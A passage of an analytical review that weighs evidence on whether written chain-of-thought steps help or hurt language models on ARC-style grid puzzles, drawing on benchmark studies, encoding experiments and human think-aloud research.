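A solver groups the touching grey cells into objects, counts the cells in each (four, two and one), compares the counts and fills in the colours. Each stage depends on the one before, but within a stage the solver can process all the objects at once. A larger grid with 20 compact objects would still need about the same number of stages, so a transformer could plausibly solve such a puzzle in one pass. Long, winding objects would be harder, because the solver would have to trace a connection from cell to cell to tell whether two distant cells belong together.

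In the second grid, a red line starts in the bottom left corner and moves right. It turns left when it meets a grey cell and right when it meets a blue one, until it leaves the grid.

```
input          output
0 0 0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0 2 0
0 0 1 0 0 0    0 0 1 0 2 0
0 0 0 0 0 5    0 0 2 2 2 5
0 0 0 0 0 0    0 0 2 0 0 0
2 0 0 5 0 0    2 2 2 5 0 0
```

Counting rows from the top and columns from the left, the working goes like this:

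1. The line moves right along row 5 until the grey cell in column 4 stops it at column 3. It turns left and heads up.
2. It climbs column 3 until the blue cell in row 2 stops it at row 3. It turns right and heads right.
3. It moves along row 3 until the grey cell in column 6 stops it at column 5. It turns left and heads up.
4. It climbs column 5, meets nothing and leaves through row 1.

Each step needs the position and direction from the step before. If the first grey cell were one column further right, the line would go up column 4 and leave the grid without hitting anything else, so steps 2 to 4 would all change. A solver can't work out the steps in parallel without considering many possible paths. This grid has three turns, few enough for a large model to handle in one pass, but a grid with 20 turns would need at least 20 dependent operations. Writing down the position after each turn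 reduces every step to a look-up.

ARC's answer format complicates this argument. The theorem of Li, Liu and colleagues concerns problems whose answer is a single token, whereas an ARC answer can have 900 cells. A model writes these one after another, so even a direct answer involves many passes, each of which can use the cells already written. This helps little in the grid above, because the model writes the top row first and the position of the red cell in that row depends on all three turns. But if the puzzle is flipped so that the line starts at the top, each row of the answer records how far the line has got, and the answer itself provides the intermediate steps. Written steps should therefore matter most when the beginning of the output depends on the end of the calculation.

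A more serious problem is that finding the rule can also take several dependent steps. In the first grid, the largest object is also the leftmost and the only one more than a column wide, so three rules would explain its colour. A solver has to check each against the demonstrations and, if none fits, propose another. For the recolouring task, finding the rule may take more steps than applying it.

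Written steps could help with this checking, but only if the right rule is among the candidates. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) analyses reasoning as a choice among possible next steps, and assumes that the model can already tell which steps are plausible. The model may well be unable to do this when an ARC rule is unfamiliar, and the analysis does not cover that case.

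### Which ARC tasks should gain

On this view, written steps should help with tasks in which a path or pattern develops over many stages, shapes have to fit around one another, or several rules apply in sequence. They should help much less with recolouring, reflection, rotation and simple shifts. Gains should also be larger on ARC-AGI-2, which combines rules more often. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, calls such combinations the hardest category, partly because the solver has to keep track of intermediate results.

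*A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* (Ingram and Merritt, 2025) offers a way to estimate how many tasks fall on each side. It sorts ARC's 400 public training tasks by the operations in programs that another researcher wrote to generate new examples of each task. Recolouring makes up 24.8% of the tasks and single-step rearrangements 13.0%. On the other side, 28 tasks involve packing shapes into a space, five repeat an operation until nothing changes, and 31 require tracing paths or relations between objects. These 64 tasks are 16% of the set, and adding the 38 that chain several spatial operations brings the share to about a quarter.

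This count is rough and possibly too low, since the sorting rules put some tasks with loops into other groups. But it supports the claim that most ARC tasks don't need long calculations to apply their rules. It also makes DeepSeek's 14.5-point gain hard to explain by calculation alone. If the evaluation set had a similar mix, written steps would have had to turn failures into correct answers on nearly all of the 16%. Either the evaluation tasks are more sequential, or steps also help with something else, such as checking candidate rules.

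The best test would score one model with and without steps on each type of task, but the evidence by task type is less direct. Ingram and Merritt reanalysed results from another team, which had trained 400 vision transformers, one for each training task, to produce the output grid directly. With up to a million examples per task, these models solved 77.7% of test puzzles on the recolouring tasks and 51.9% on the packing and repetition tasks, as the calculation view predicts. But they also solved 75.8% on the path-tracing tasks, where that view predicts trouble. Ingram and Merritt suggest that a million examples of one rule let a model memorise patterns it would otherwise have to work out. Across all 400 tasks, the correlation between their difficulty ratings and the scores was only 0.10.

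In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained copies of the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same synthetic puzzles, some to write a Python program for the rule and others to output the grid directly. In one version, the programs solved 11.1% of the evaluation tasks and the direct answers 13.5%, but the two together solved 19.5% because they mostly succeeded on different tasks. On ConceptARC, programs did better at counting, while direct answers did better at judging whether a shape was more horizontal or more vertical. The calculation view predicts this division. However, a computer ran the programs and threw out those that failed the demonstrations, so the result shows the value of exact execution and checking more than the value of steps in words.

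Counting and ordering also remain hard for models that write out long reasoning. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, built 100 new puzzles for each of ConceptARC's 16 concepts and tested eight open-weight reasoning models. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 83.3% of puzzles about centres and 80.7% of those about extending shapes to a boundary, but only 40.3% of ordering puzzles and 33.3% of counting puzzles. The study had no direct-answer condition, so it didn't measure how much the written steps helped.

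*From Reasoning to Generalization* (Lei, Ehinger and colleagues, 2025) includes an ARC counterpart to Sprague and colleagues' comparison with a symbolic solver. It tested four reasoning models on the 400 evaluation tasks. The models either described a solution in words and applied it themselves, or wrote Python code for a computer to run. With a single attempt, code helped OpenAI's o3-mini (24.5% against 20.5%) but made little difference for two others and hurt the fourth. When the models could try up to 12 times, keeping the first solution that reproduced the demonstrations, all four did better with code. For these models, exact calculation seems to have been more useful for testing candidate rules than for producing the final grid.

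## The view that written steps disturb pattern matching

The calculation view explains why written steps might add little on many ARC tasks, but not why they would lower scores. In *The Curse of CoT*, Tianshi Zheng, Yixiang Chen and colleagues found that written steps often do lower scores. They tested 16 models on problems where the solver has to work out a rule from examples, and most models did better when they answered directly. The researchers argue that a language model can pick up a pattern from examples without stating it, which is called in-context learning, and that writing out reasoning interferes with this.

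The losses are well documented for the models of early 2025. The explanation is less certain, especially for ARC, because the experiments behind it mostly used other kinds of problems. It must also account for the later result of Moghe and Chin, whose model nearly doubled its ARC score with written steps.

### Sixteen models and nine datasets

The study used 8,594 problems from nine datasets. Four are symbolic puzzles: ARC (835 items), MiniARC (149), 1D-ARC (901) and a version of RAVEN (1,259) that replaces the drawn figures with symbols. Four more involve translating between an artificial code and either English or made-up words. In the last, List Function, the model sees pairs of number lists and must apply the rule that links them to a new list.

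Zheng and colleagues used two prompts that differed only in their final instruction. For a direct answer, the model had to reply in JSON with a single answer field and no explanation. For chain-of-thought, it had to reason first, and the JSON had a reasoning field before the answer field. Neither prompt contained a worked example, so the comparison isolates the steps much as Moghe and Chin's does. They wrote the two procedures as probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given":

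- direct answering: *p*(answer | test input, demonstrations, instructions)
- chain-of-thought: *p*(steps | test input, demonstrations, instructions) × *p*(answer | steps, test input, demonstrations, instructions)

The chain-of-thought formula gives the joint probability of one set of steps and an answer. The full probability of the answer is the sum over every set of steps the model might write, though at temperature 0, which the study used, it writes only one. The demonstrations appear in both formulas, so a model that has written steps still has all the information it had without them. If its score falls, it must be using that information less well.

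Direct answers beat chain-of-thought by an average of 5.10 percentage points over the nine datasets, which is 20.42% of the chain-of-thought score. The relative advantage was 41.88% on the four symbolic datasets and about 10% on the language datasets. Written steps cut the average score from 17.25% to 7.37% on RAVEN, from 17.11% to 10.36% on MiniARC, from 41.30% to 34.93% on 1D-ARC and from 10.01% to 7.50% on ARC. More elaborate prompts scored even further below direct answering. The gap was 8.02 points for ReAct, which has the model alternate between thoughts, actions and observations, and 9.64 points for a one-prompt version of tree of thoughts, in which the model imagines three experts conferring.

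The ARC results cover 14 models, because the two Gemma models could not take in prompts of that length.

| Model | Direct (%) | With steps (%) | Change (points) | Average tokens with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.93 | 12.81 | −3.12 | 800 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.95 | 2.75 | −1.20 | 1,325 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.66 | 8.02 | −2.64 | 645 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16.45 | 10.42 | −6.03 | 699 |
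| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.31 | 1.92 | −2.39 | 1,681 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.98 | 11.14 | −0.84 | 1,022 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.36 | 0.48 | +0.12 | 672 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 10.30 | 5.99 | −4.31 | 1,768 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 11.26 | 7.90 | −3.36 | 728 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17.25 | 13.41 | −3.84 | 788 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.25 | 10.06 | −4.19 | 868 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.09 | 4.55 | +0.46 | 459 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.51 | 5.15 | −0.36 | 632 |
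| GPT-4o | 13.77 | 10.42 | −3.35 | 709 |

Twelve of the 14 models scored lower with written steps. Mistral 7B gained about one item and GPT-3.5 about four. If steps made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time, but the models share much of their training data and were tested on the same puzzles, so they are not 14 independent trials. The study tested each model on 835 items, which avoids the sample-size problem of the 50-task experiments.

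Zheng and colleagues observed that small models suffered most from written steps, while large ones sometimes came close to their direct scores. That is true on 1D-ARC, where the three Llama models lost 9.99, 7.89 and 2.11 points, from smallest to largest, and GPT-4o gained 1.89. But on ARC the larger Llama models lost more, with drops of 1.20, 2.64 and 6.03 points in the same order. This is partly because a model that solves 4% of the items cannot lose six points. Even as a share of the direct score, though, the losses were 30%, 25% and 37%, so size alone did not protect a model on two-dimensional grids in this study.

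The gap in favour of direct answers also widened with more demonstrations when the researchers varied the number from 3 to 15 on List Function and on COGS, one of the language datasets. This is what one would expect if direct answering relies on matching patterns, which gets easier with more examples. ARC tasks average 3.3 demonstrations, at the low end of that range.

### Filler text and relocated steps

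The simplest explanation for the losses is that written steps put distance between the examples and the answer. In a direct prompt for the moving bar, the model sees several input-output pairs, then one more input, and only has to continue the series. If it first writes 500 tokens of prose, the answer no longer comes right after the series. Zheng and colleagues made this their first hypothesis and tested it on six models.

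To separate the effect of the steps' length from that of their content, they had the models write filler before answering. In one version the models recited one, two, four or eight Shakespeare sonnets, at roughly 150 tokens each. In the other the models counted down to one from 50, 100, 200 or 400, at about three tokens per number. The filler ran from 150 to 1,200 tokens, while real steps typically took 150 to 500. Scores generally fell as the filler grew longer, except with the countdown on COGS, where models often refused to count down from 200 or 400.

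On MiniARC and COGS, however, filler lowered accuracy less than real reasoning did, even when the filler was longer. So distance can explain only part of the loss, and the content of the steps must explain the rest. The dots in Wei and colleagues' arithmetic experiment did not lower accuracy, but they were far shorter than a sonnet.

The researchers also tried the reverse, keeping the content of the steps but removing the distance they put between the demonstrations and the answer. They collected each model's steps, had GPT-4o mini delete any final answer, and placed the rest before the demonstrations. The model then answered directly. Scores rose well above ordinary chain-of-thought but stayed below plain direct answering, which again suggests that distance and content both lower scores.

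This experiment is harder to interpret than the one with filler. Moving the steps to the top of the prompt puts the demonstrations back next to the answer, but it also makes the steps easier to ignore, because they now come before the problem they discuss. Deleting the conclusions may also have helped by removing wrong answers that the model would otherwise have copied. Either change could improve the score even if distance had no effect.

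### Wrong rules and right answers

The content of the written steps could hurt performance if the model writes down the wrong rule, or if it writes down the right one but applies it badly. Zheng and colleagues tested these possibilities separately on List Function, which uses lists of numbers, and on MiniSCAN, where the solver has to work out what made-up words stand for and how they reorder or repeat other words. In the rule-finding test, the model wrote the List Function rule as a Python function, which the researchers ran on all the available inputs. It described the MiniSCAN rule in words, and a second model judged the description, agreeing with human judges 97.22% of the time. In the application test, the model was given the correct rule and only had to apply it.

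All six models did worse at finding rules than at applying them, on both datasets. On List Function, the share of problems where a model passed both tests was close to its chain-of-thought score, as one would expect if it found a rule and then followed it. On MiniSCAN, models passed both tests on only 5.32% of problems but answered 16.65% correctly with chain-of-thought. About two-thirds of their correct answers must therefore have come from something other than the rule they could state.

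In one published example, the hidden rule was to return every number after the first 0, so the list 18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93 should become 53, 40, 93. Llama 3.1 405B wrote that the rule picks out numbers smaller than the one before them, with an exception for zeros. It turned this into a Python function that would have returned 89, 21, 53, 40, but then gave the correct answer.

Cases like this led the researchers to propose what they call an explicit-implicit duality. They argue that an answer after written steps draws on both explicit reasoning, in which the model states a rule and follows it, and implicit pattern recognition of the sort that produces a direct answer. Among the chain-of-thought successes, cases where the model stated a wrong rule but also solved the problem directly outnumbered cases where it stated the right rule but failed to solve the problem directly, by 7.5 to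 1 on List Function and 3.6 to 1 on MiniSCAN. The researchers concluded that written steps hurt performance both because models state poor rules and because the extra text weakens the implicit process that might have made up for them.

Those ratios probably overstate the implicit share. A rule can be wrong in general and still give the right output for one test input, as flipping the grid does for the moving bar, so some "implicit" successes may come from a model faithfully following a flawed rule. The classification also treats a correct direct answer as proof that the model used the implicit process after writing the steps, but either method may solve an easy problem. The Llama example is more convincing than the totals because its stated rule and answer plainly disagree.

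The evidence has a larger gap for ARC, because List Function and MiniSCAN don't use grids and their answers are short. A model has far more chances to make a mistake when applying a known rule to a grid of several hundred cells than when writing out three numbers, so the finding that models are worse at finding rules than at applying them may not hold for ARC.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) present evidence that models hold more information than their direct answers show. Just before a model began a short answer, they rotated its internal state once towards a direction they had built for that question. Across 25 tasks, this raised the average direct score of Llama 3.1 8B from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for chain-of-thought. The score of Qwen 2.5 7B rose from 52% to 86%, compared with 77% for chain-of-thought.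 The short answers used about a tenth as many tokens as the written steps.

So for many questions, a short route to the answer exists inside the model. But Mehrafarin and Konstas built each direction by checking which internal states led to the correct answer on that same question. Their method therefore needs the correct answer in advance, and doesn't show that a model could find the short route alone. Without the rotation, written steps beat direct answers by more than 20 points on both models.

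### Reasoning models that wrote 40 times as much

Reasoning models might avoid the problem, since they can propose a rule, check it and try another. Zheng and colleagues compared three of them with four ordinary models that answered directly, using MiniARC, COGS and RAVEN but not ARC itself.

| Model | Answered | MiniARC (%) | COGS (%) | RAVEN (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | directly | 23.49 | 20.40 | 23.67 | 22.52 |
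| Gemini 1.5 Pro | directly | 24.83 | 36.00 | 24.31 | 28.38 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | directly | 26.71 | 24.40 | 25.34 | 25.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | directly | 27.52 | 30.80 | 21.05 | 26.46 |
| QwQ-32B | after long reasoning | 18.70 | 13.00 | 8.82 | 13.51 |
| o1-mini | after long reasoning | 30.20 | 10.60 | 15.25 | 18.68 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | after long reasoning | 28.86 | 24.00 | 27.56 | 26.81 |

The reasoning models wrote about 40 times as many tokens as the ordinary models, and on average they performed the same or worse. On each of the two puzzle sets, however, the best reasoning model narrowly beat the best direct answers, although o1-mini's lead on MiniARC was about four puzzles out of 149.

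The most useful comparison is between the two DeepSeek models, because DeepSeek made R1 by further training the base model of V3. On MiniARC, V3 scored 27.52% directly and 15.44% with chain-of-thought, while R1 scored 28.86%. On RAVEN, the three scores were 21.05%, 8.98% and 27.56%. R1 recovered everything that V3 lost by writing steps, even though it wrote more than 2,000 tokens per problem, compared with V3's 400 to 700. If the main problem were that steps put distance between the demonstrations and the answer, R1 should have done worse than V3. The content of the steps and the model's skill at producing them seem to matter more than their length.

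### People who think aloud

Psychologists have found that people do worse on many tasks when they put their thoughts into words. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) used six of these tasks as a guide to where written steps might hurt a language model. They expected harm only where people's difficulty comes from language or the way they generalise, because a model might share these causes, and not where it comes from a limit such as short-term memory.

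The models did worse on three tasks when they reasoned first. In one, which tested learning of an artificial grammar, the model saw 15 strings of letters generated by a hidden set of rules and had to judge whether a new string fitted them. GPT-4o got 87.5% right when it answered directly and 64.4% after reasoning, compared with 50% for guessing. On a subset of 440 problems, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7%, against 94.0% for GPT-4o's direct answers, but these are different models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose accuracy did not fall on this task.

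The next task was to pick out a face from five candidates after seeing another picture of the same person. All six vision models did worse with written steps, though for one of them the drop was not statistically significant. In the third task, the model had to learn labels for ten vehicles over repeated passes with feedback. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time, while each vehicle's unique colour identified it exactly. GPT-4o learned all the labels in 2.9 passes when it answered directly and needed 12.5 with reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning led the model to keep returning to the 80% rule, even though its context already contained every correct label.

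Written reasoning did not consistently hurt performance on the other three tasks. When models had to spot contradictions between two statements, it raised GPT-4o from near chance to about 94% on the two larger sets of questions, though Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus lost a few points on those sets. Reasoning made no significant difference when models judged how full a glass must be to spill at the same angle as another. It mostly helped models choose the best of four apartments from long lists of features.

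More recent work on images is consistent with the face experiment. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) compares direct answers with chain-of-thought in models that take both images and text. It reports that chain-of-thought lowered performance by an average of 4.6% at locating things in a picture, 3.3% on image questions that need outside knowledge, and 4.8% at counting objects.

The human parallel gives good reason to expect written steps to harm some kinds of pattern learning, but rather weak reason to expect harm on ARC, where patterns are easier to put into words. People who learn an artificial grammar can often sort the strings without being able to say how, and faces differ in ways that most languages have no words for. An ARC rule, by contrast, usually fits in a sentence, and a model can write down the exact colour and position of each cell. ARC also has no exceptions like those that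 misled GPT-4o in the vehicle task, because a rule that fails on one demonstration is wrong.

The human studies closest to ARC use Raven's Progressive Matrices, the test on which RAVEN is based, and they mostly found that thinking aloud does not lower scores. Fox and Charness (2010), in *How to Gain Eleven IQ Points in Ten Minutes*, asked people to say their thoughts aloud while solving the matrices. Older adults who did so scored higher than older adults who worked in silence, by 0.73 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.92 in a replication with 30 people whose average age was 73. Younger adults' scores did not change, according to Double and Birney's (2019) review, *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*. Thinking aloud also did not change older adults' results on mental multiplication, learning word pairs or comparing rotated cubes. Fox and Charness found no evidence that it helped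 older people ignore irrelevant information, and the gain has no agreed explanation.

Double and Birney also describe a meta-analysis of 94 studies in which voicing one's thoughts made no difference on average, while explaining them improved performance. Chain-of-thought prompting is closer to explaining. The matrices may suit verbal reasoning because solving them relies on categories and relations that people have words for, such as "diamond" or "horizontal" (*Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing and the culture-fairness of visuo-spatial intelligence tests*). Most ARC puzzles also rely on such categories and relations.

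There is better evidence that talking hurts performance on insight problems, which people tend to solve suddenly after seeing the problem in a new way. In *Dissociable Effects of Verbalization on Solving Insight and Non-Insight Problems*, Macchi, Poli and Caravona (2025) gave 120 students one of two problems. The insight problem was to move one line so that a stick-figure deer looks in another direction, and the other was a code in which letters stand for digits. Half of each group had to talk throughout. Talking made the deer puzzle harder and the letter code much easier. The study used only one problem of each type, so the result may partly reflect those particular puzzles, and the earlier studies it reviews had conflicting results on whether talking hurts insight at all.

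In one of those earlier studies, people who repeated a fixed series of numbers aloud solved more visual insight problems than people who worked in silence. Reciting numbers lowered the language models' scores. A person can mutter numbers while some other process works on the problem, but a language model has to produce the numbers and the answer in the same sequence of tokens. The two effects probably have different causes, so the human results are more useful for suggesting experiments on models than for explaining what the models do.

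### A loss in 2025 and a gain in 2026

Moghe and Chin's result is the hardest for this view to explain. They used nearly the same pair of prompts as Zheng and colleagues, and written steps raised DeepSeek V3.2's ARC score by 14.5 points, whereas its predecessor V3 had lost 3.12. Without written steps, the two models scored almost the same, at 15.50% and 15.93%. The Qwen models changed similarly between generations. Qwen2.5 72B scored slightly lower with written steps, while Qwen3-235B gained 11 points on a sample of 99 tasks.

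The choice of tasks is unlikely to explain the reversal. The number of ARC items, 835, matches the number of test inputs in all 800 public tasks, so the set probably includes the easier training tasks, while Moghe and Chin used only the 400 evaluation tasks. If so, V3.2 was somewhat better than V3 at answering directly, but the difference in tasks doesn't obviously explain why written steps would hurt one model and help the other.

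A more likely cause is that V3.2 wrote more and better steps. V3 used about 800 tokens per item, while V3.2, judging by its costs, used a few thousand. V3.2's reinforcement learning may also have led it to check candidate rules in the reasoning field, as R1 was trained to do. Neither study lets us separate the effect of length from that of training.

The duality account can absorb this change with little strain, because it never required written steps to hurt in every case. Suppose that with steps a model finds and correctly applies the right rule on a share *r* of tasks, and that on the remaining tasks the implicit process still gets the answer with probability *s*. Its score with steps is then

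*r* + (1 − *r*)*s*.

If the model's direct score is *d*, steps help whenever *r* is greater than (*d* − *s*)/(1 − *s*). Both DeepSeek models had a direct score of about 16%. Suppose, for illustration, that writing steps cuts the implicit process's success rate, *s*, to 10%. Steps then help if the model can reason its way to the right rule on more than about 7% of tasks. V3's score of 12.81% with steps corresponds to an *r* of about 3%, and V3.2's 30% to about 22%. On these assumptions, a modest improvement at finding rules in writing is enough for steps to raise a model's score instead of lowering it.

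Written steps may still disturb pattern matching somewhat, even in the newer model. V3.2 solved some tasks directly that it apparently failed with the reasoning field, and in some of these a plausible but wrong rule may have displaced a correct first guess. A model that answered each task both ways and could submit two answers would still solve many of them.

Formatting errors may also have contributed to the 2025 losses. Zheng and colleagues asked for JSON in the prompt, whereas Moghe and Chin enforced the format. Long reasoning inside a JSON field is error-prone, since a stray quotation mark or line break can make the whole reply unreadable to a scoring program. This may be what happened to Mistral Small 3 in the 2025 study, which solved 47.50% of 1D-ARC directly and 0.00% with the ReAct prompt. Poor reasoning rarely produces a score of zero on 901 puzzles. No capable model had such an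 extreme result with chain-of-thought, so formatting errors probably explain a small part of the loss at most, but a count of unreadable replies under each prompt would settle the question. To separate the remaining causes, one could run V3 and V3.2 on the same 400 tasks, with the format enforced for both and V3.2's steps capped at 800 tokens in one condition.

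## The view that the model misreads the puzzle

A model that states the wrong rule for an ARC task may have misread the grids or reasoned badly about them. Some researchers think misreading is more common and that written steps do little to fix it, because the steps can only build on what the model has already taken from the input. If a model treats the two cells of the moving bar as unrelated marks, a longer explanation just adds detail to the mistake.

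There is strong evidence that the form of the input matters. In 2023, GPT-4 solved 90 of 150 puzzles with horizontal objects, but only one of 150 when the objects in the same puzzles were vertical. The evidence that written steps can't make up for misreading the input is weaker. It comes mostly from questions about photographs, where the most detailed study found that models often had the right answer until they wrote a false sentence.

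### How a vertical bar comes apart

The test input of the moving-bar puzzle, written as text, is `2 0 0\n2 0 0\n0 0 0`, so the bar's two red cells are not next to each other in the string. If the bar lay along the top row, the string would be `2 2 0\n0 0 0\n0 0 0`, with the two 2s side by side.

A transformer can connect any token with any earlier one, so distance alone should not be an obstacle. The harder part is knowing which token to connect. If each cell and each line break counts as one item, the cell to the right is always the next item, but the cell below is *w* + 1 items further on, where *w* is the width of the grid. That is four items in a grid three cells wide and 31 in a grid 30 cells wide, so the model has to work out the distance again for each grid width.

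Xu and colleagues tested how much this matters with three kinds of ARC-like task, called fill, move and pile. They made 50 horizontal and 50 vertical puzzles of each kind, identical except for a quarter turn. The table shows how many GPT-4 solved, first when given the grids as text and then when given lists of objects that another program had extracted.

| Task | Grid, horizontal | Grid, vertical | Object list, horizontal | Object list, vertical |
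|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill | 46 | 1 | 48 | 49 |
| Move | 12 | 0 | 21 | 20 |
| Pile | 32 | 0 | 42 | 37 |
| Total out of 150 | 90 | 1 | 111 | 106 |

The grid prompt was the best one from their earlier comparison and included two worked examples with steps. Prompting for steps therefore did not fix the poor results on the vertical puzzles, although GPT-4 often didn't write steps when prompted to. GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models solved almost no puzzles in either direction, so the result is based only on GPT-4.

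The test also can't distinguish errors in reading the puzzle from errors in writing the answer. GPT-4 had to produce its answer row by row, so a vertical object was as scattered in the output as in the input. The model could have recognised the object and still failed to write it correctly.

In one-row puzzles, an object's cells are not scattered through the text. 1D-ARC has 900 of these puzzles, 50 for each of 18 kinds of transformation. GPT-4 solved 374 (42%), adding up the results for each kind, compared with 26% of the 50 two-dimensional tasks. Some of its failures on the one-row puzzles have little to do with finding objects. It solved 33 of 50 puzzles in which a block moves by one cell, but 13 when the block moves by two and 12 when it moves by three. The block is an unbroken run of text in all three cases, so counting is a more likely cause. *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction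 and Reasoning Corpus* (2025) describes a different type of solver that did better than language models on 1D-ARC, reaching 83.1%.

Written steps also lowered scores on 1D-ARC in Zheng and colleagues' study. Scattered objects can't explain that loss, because one-row puzzles have none.

### Objects from another program

The object lists in the table came from ARGA, the search program that had already solved the 50 ARC tasks. Xu and colleagues used only its first stage, which groups cells into objects, and gave GPT-4 the objects and their attributes in place of the grid. For the moving bar, the list would contain a single red object and its two positions. With the object lists, GPT-4 solved 23 of the 50 tasks, up from 13, and 757 of the 900 one-row puzzles, up from 374.

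The gain on the 50 tasks probably overstates what better reading can do. ARGA has several ways of grouping cells, and Xu and colleagues used the one that ARGA had found best for solving each task, which gives a hint about the rule. On all 400 training tasks, the lists raised GPT-4's score only from 81 to 97, and ten of the 16 extra successes came from the 50 selected tasks. On the other 350, the score rose from 68 to 74. GPT-4 also answered with a list of objects, so the method removed the need to write a grid as well as the need to read one.

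Better input was associated with better written reasoning. Xu and colleagues checked the steps by hand and found correct reasoning in three of the 13 tasks GPT-4 solved from grids, and in 20 of the 23 it solved from object lists. But cleaner input did not reliably make chain-of-thought prompting more useful. With plain object lists, GPT-4 succeeded in 37 of 100 attempts directly and 43 with worked examples. When the lists also described relations between objects, it again succeeded in 37 directly but only 28 with worked examples.

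If step-by-step reasoning can't repair a misreading of the puzzle, it should help least when the encoding is poor. In Xu and colleagues' tests with grids, GPT-4 instead gained most with the two encodings that scored lowest under direct prompting. The counts are too small to be conclusive, but they don't support the strong form of the misreading view.

### Encodings tested since 2025

ARC Prize gives models the grids as text, and the best models now solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-1 that way, so splitting objects across lines is no longer a barrier for the strongest models. The way a task is represented still affects their answers, though. Land had models work on each ARC-AGI-2 task separately through text, images and code, and found that the candidate answers clustered differently across the three.

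Familiarity with the symbols seems to matter too. Beger and colleagues replaced every digit in the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 with an arbitrary symbol, such as an exclamation mark for 0. The layout and the rules stayed the same, yet GPT-5.2, a reasoning model, scored substantially lower on both sets. They suspect that training on ARC tasks has fitted such models to the usual digits and perhaps taught them numerical shortcuts.

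This preliminary test supports the misreading view. GPT-5.2, run at medium reasoning effort, could have translated the symbols back into digits, which takes no insight, and then worked on the puzzles as usual. It either didn't do this or didn't do it well enough to recover its score.

According to *Stuck in the Matrix* (2025), asking models for more thorough step-by-step reasoning also did little to help them find words in a grid of letters, because they still skipped cells or miscounted positions as they wrote. Listing each letter with its row and column didn't help significantly either. Removing the spaces between letters made accuracy fall more steeply as the grids grew, because the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, joined neighbouring letters into chunks.

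*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an encoding similar to the object lists for the much larger 64×64 grids of ARC-AGI-3. An encoder that listed every cell scored 3 out of 28 on a perception test. Adding guesses about each object's role in the game, with the evidence for each guess, raised the score to 20. Adding computed relations between objects, which had hurt GPT-4, raised it to 25. But guessing that one object is the player's piece and another is the goal is already part of solving the puzzle, so the 22-point rise, like ARGA's, reflects some of the reasoning as well as better reading.

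### Puzzles shown as pictures

If models misread puzzles because the grid is flattened into text, showing them a picture should fix the problem. Lo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When 2D Tasks Meet 1D Serialization*, using tasks whose rule is known. They trained two closely related models, one that takes text and one that takes images, on the same problems. One problem was to transpose a matrix, turning its rows into columns.

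With text input, the share of fully correct answers fell from 92.7% on 12×12 matrices to 0.8% on 20×20 matrices. With images, it was 90.8% at the larger size. Counting only fully correct answers exaggerates the fall, because one wrong cell spoils an answer. Assuming errors were independent, the model got about one cell in 1,900 wrong with text input at the smaller size and one in 83 at the larger. Longer answers explain only part of the fall, because at the smaller size's error rate the model would have got 81% of the 20×20 matrices right.

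Lo and colleagues also made images of the flattened string, which gave the worst results, so the advantage came from the two-dimensional layout and not from image input as such. On Conway's Game of Life, in which a cell's next state depends on its neighbours, accuracy with text fell from 86.5% on 4×4 grids to 46.6% on 8×8 grids, while accuracy with images stayed above 99.7%. These experiments show that flattening makes spatial tasks harder to learn, but they don't compare direct answers with written steps.

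General-purpose models have not benefited in the same way from pictures of ARC puzzles. In 2023, the vision version of GPT-4 solved two of Xu and colleagues' 50 tasks. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025), which proposes combining text and images, also found that replacing text with images lowered scores. A picture shows the bar in one piece, but the model may misjudge which cells the bar covers.

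Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tried to measure how often that happens. They had GPT-4o describe each picture of a MiniARC puzzle separately, so that no description could draw on a comparison between grids. The same model then tried to solve the puzzle from the pictures and the descriptions. Its score rose from 12 of 149 puzzles (8.05%) to 30 (20.13%).

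They also read the model's reasoning on 50 puzzles and traced each failure to its earliest mistake. Without the descriptions, 38 of 44 failures began with a misread demonstration. With them, 22 of 37 did, while failures to find the rule rose from four to nine. Counting only the earliest mistake favours misreading as the explanation, because a model that misreads a grid and would also have missed the rule is counted only as having misread. The rise in failures to find the rule suggests that some of the misreadings hid this second problem.

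The descriptions are written steps, and they more than doubled the score. GPT-4o also wrote out its reasoning without them, so the content of the steps seems to have mattered. Describing one grid at a time, before looking for a rule, corrected part of its misreading. The claim that written steps can never correct a misreading is therefore wrong, at least for GPT-4o.

### Spatial questions about photographs

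Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence against written steps on visual problems in *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*. They tested 17 models on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about real scenes. Examples include which of two objects is closer and where one object lies relative to another.

Kancheti and colleagues report that chain-of-thought lowers accuracy by 3% on average. In their detailed results for seven open models without special reasoning training, the average drop is 2.5 points, ranging from 0.6 to 4.5. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 62.68% when answering directly and 59.68% with chain-of-thought, and lost accuracy on 11 of the 13 sets. The much larger 72-billion-parameter version still lost 2.6 points.

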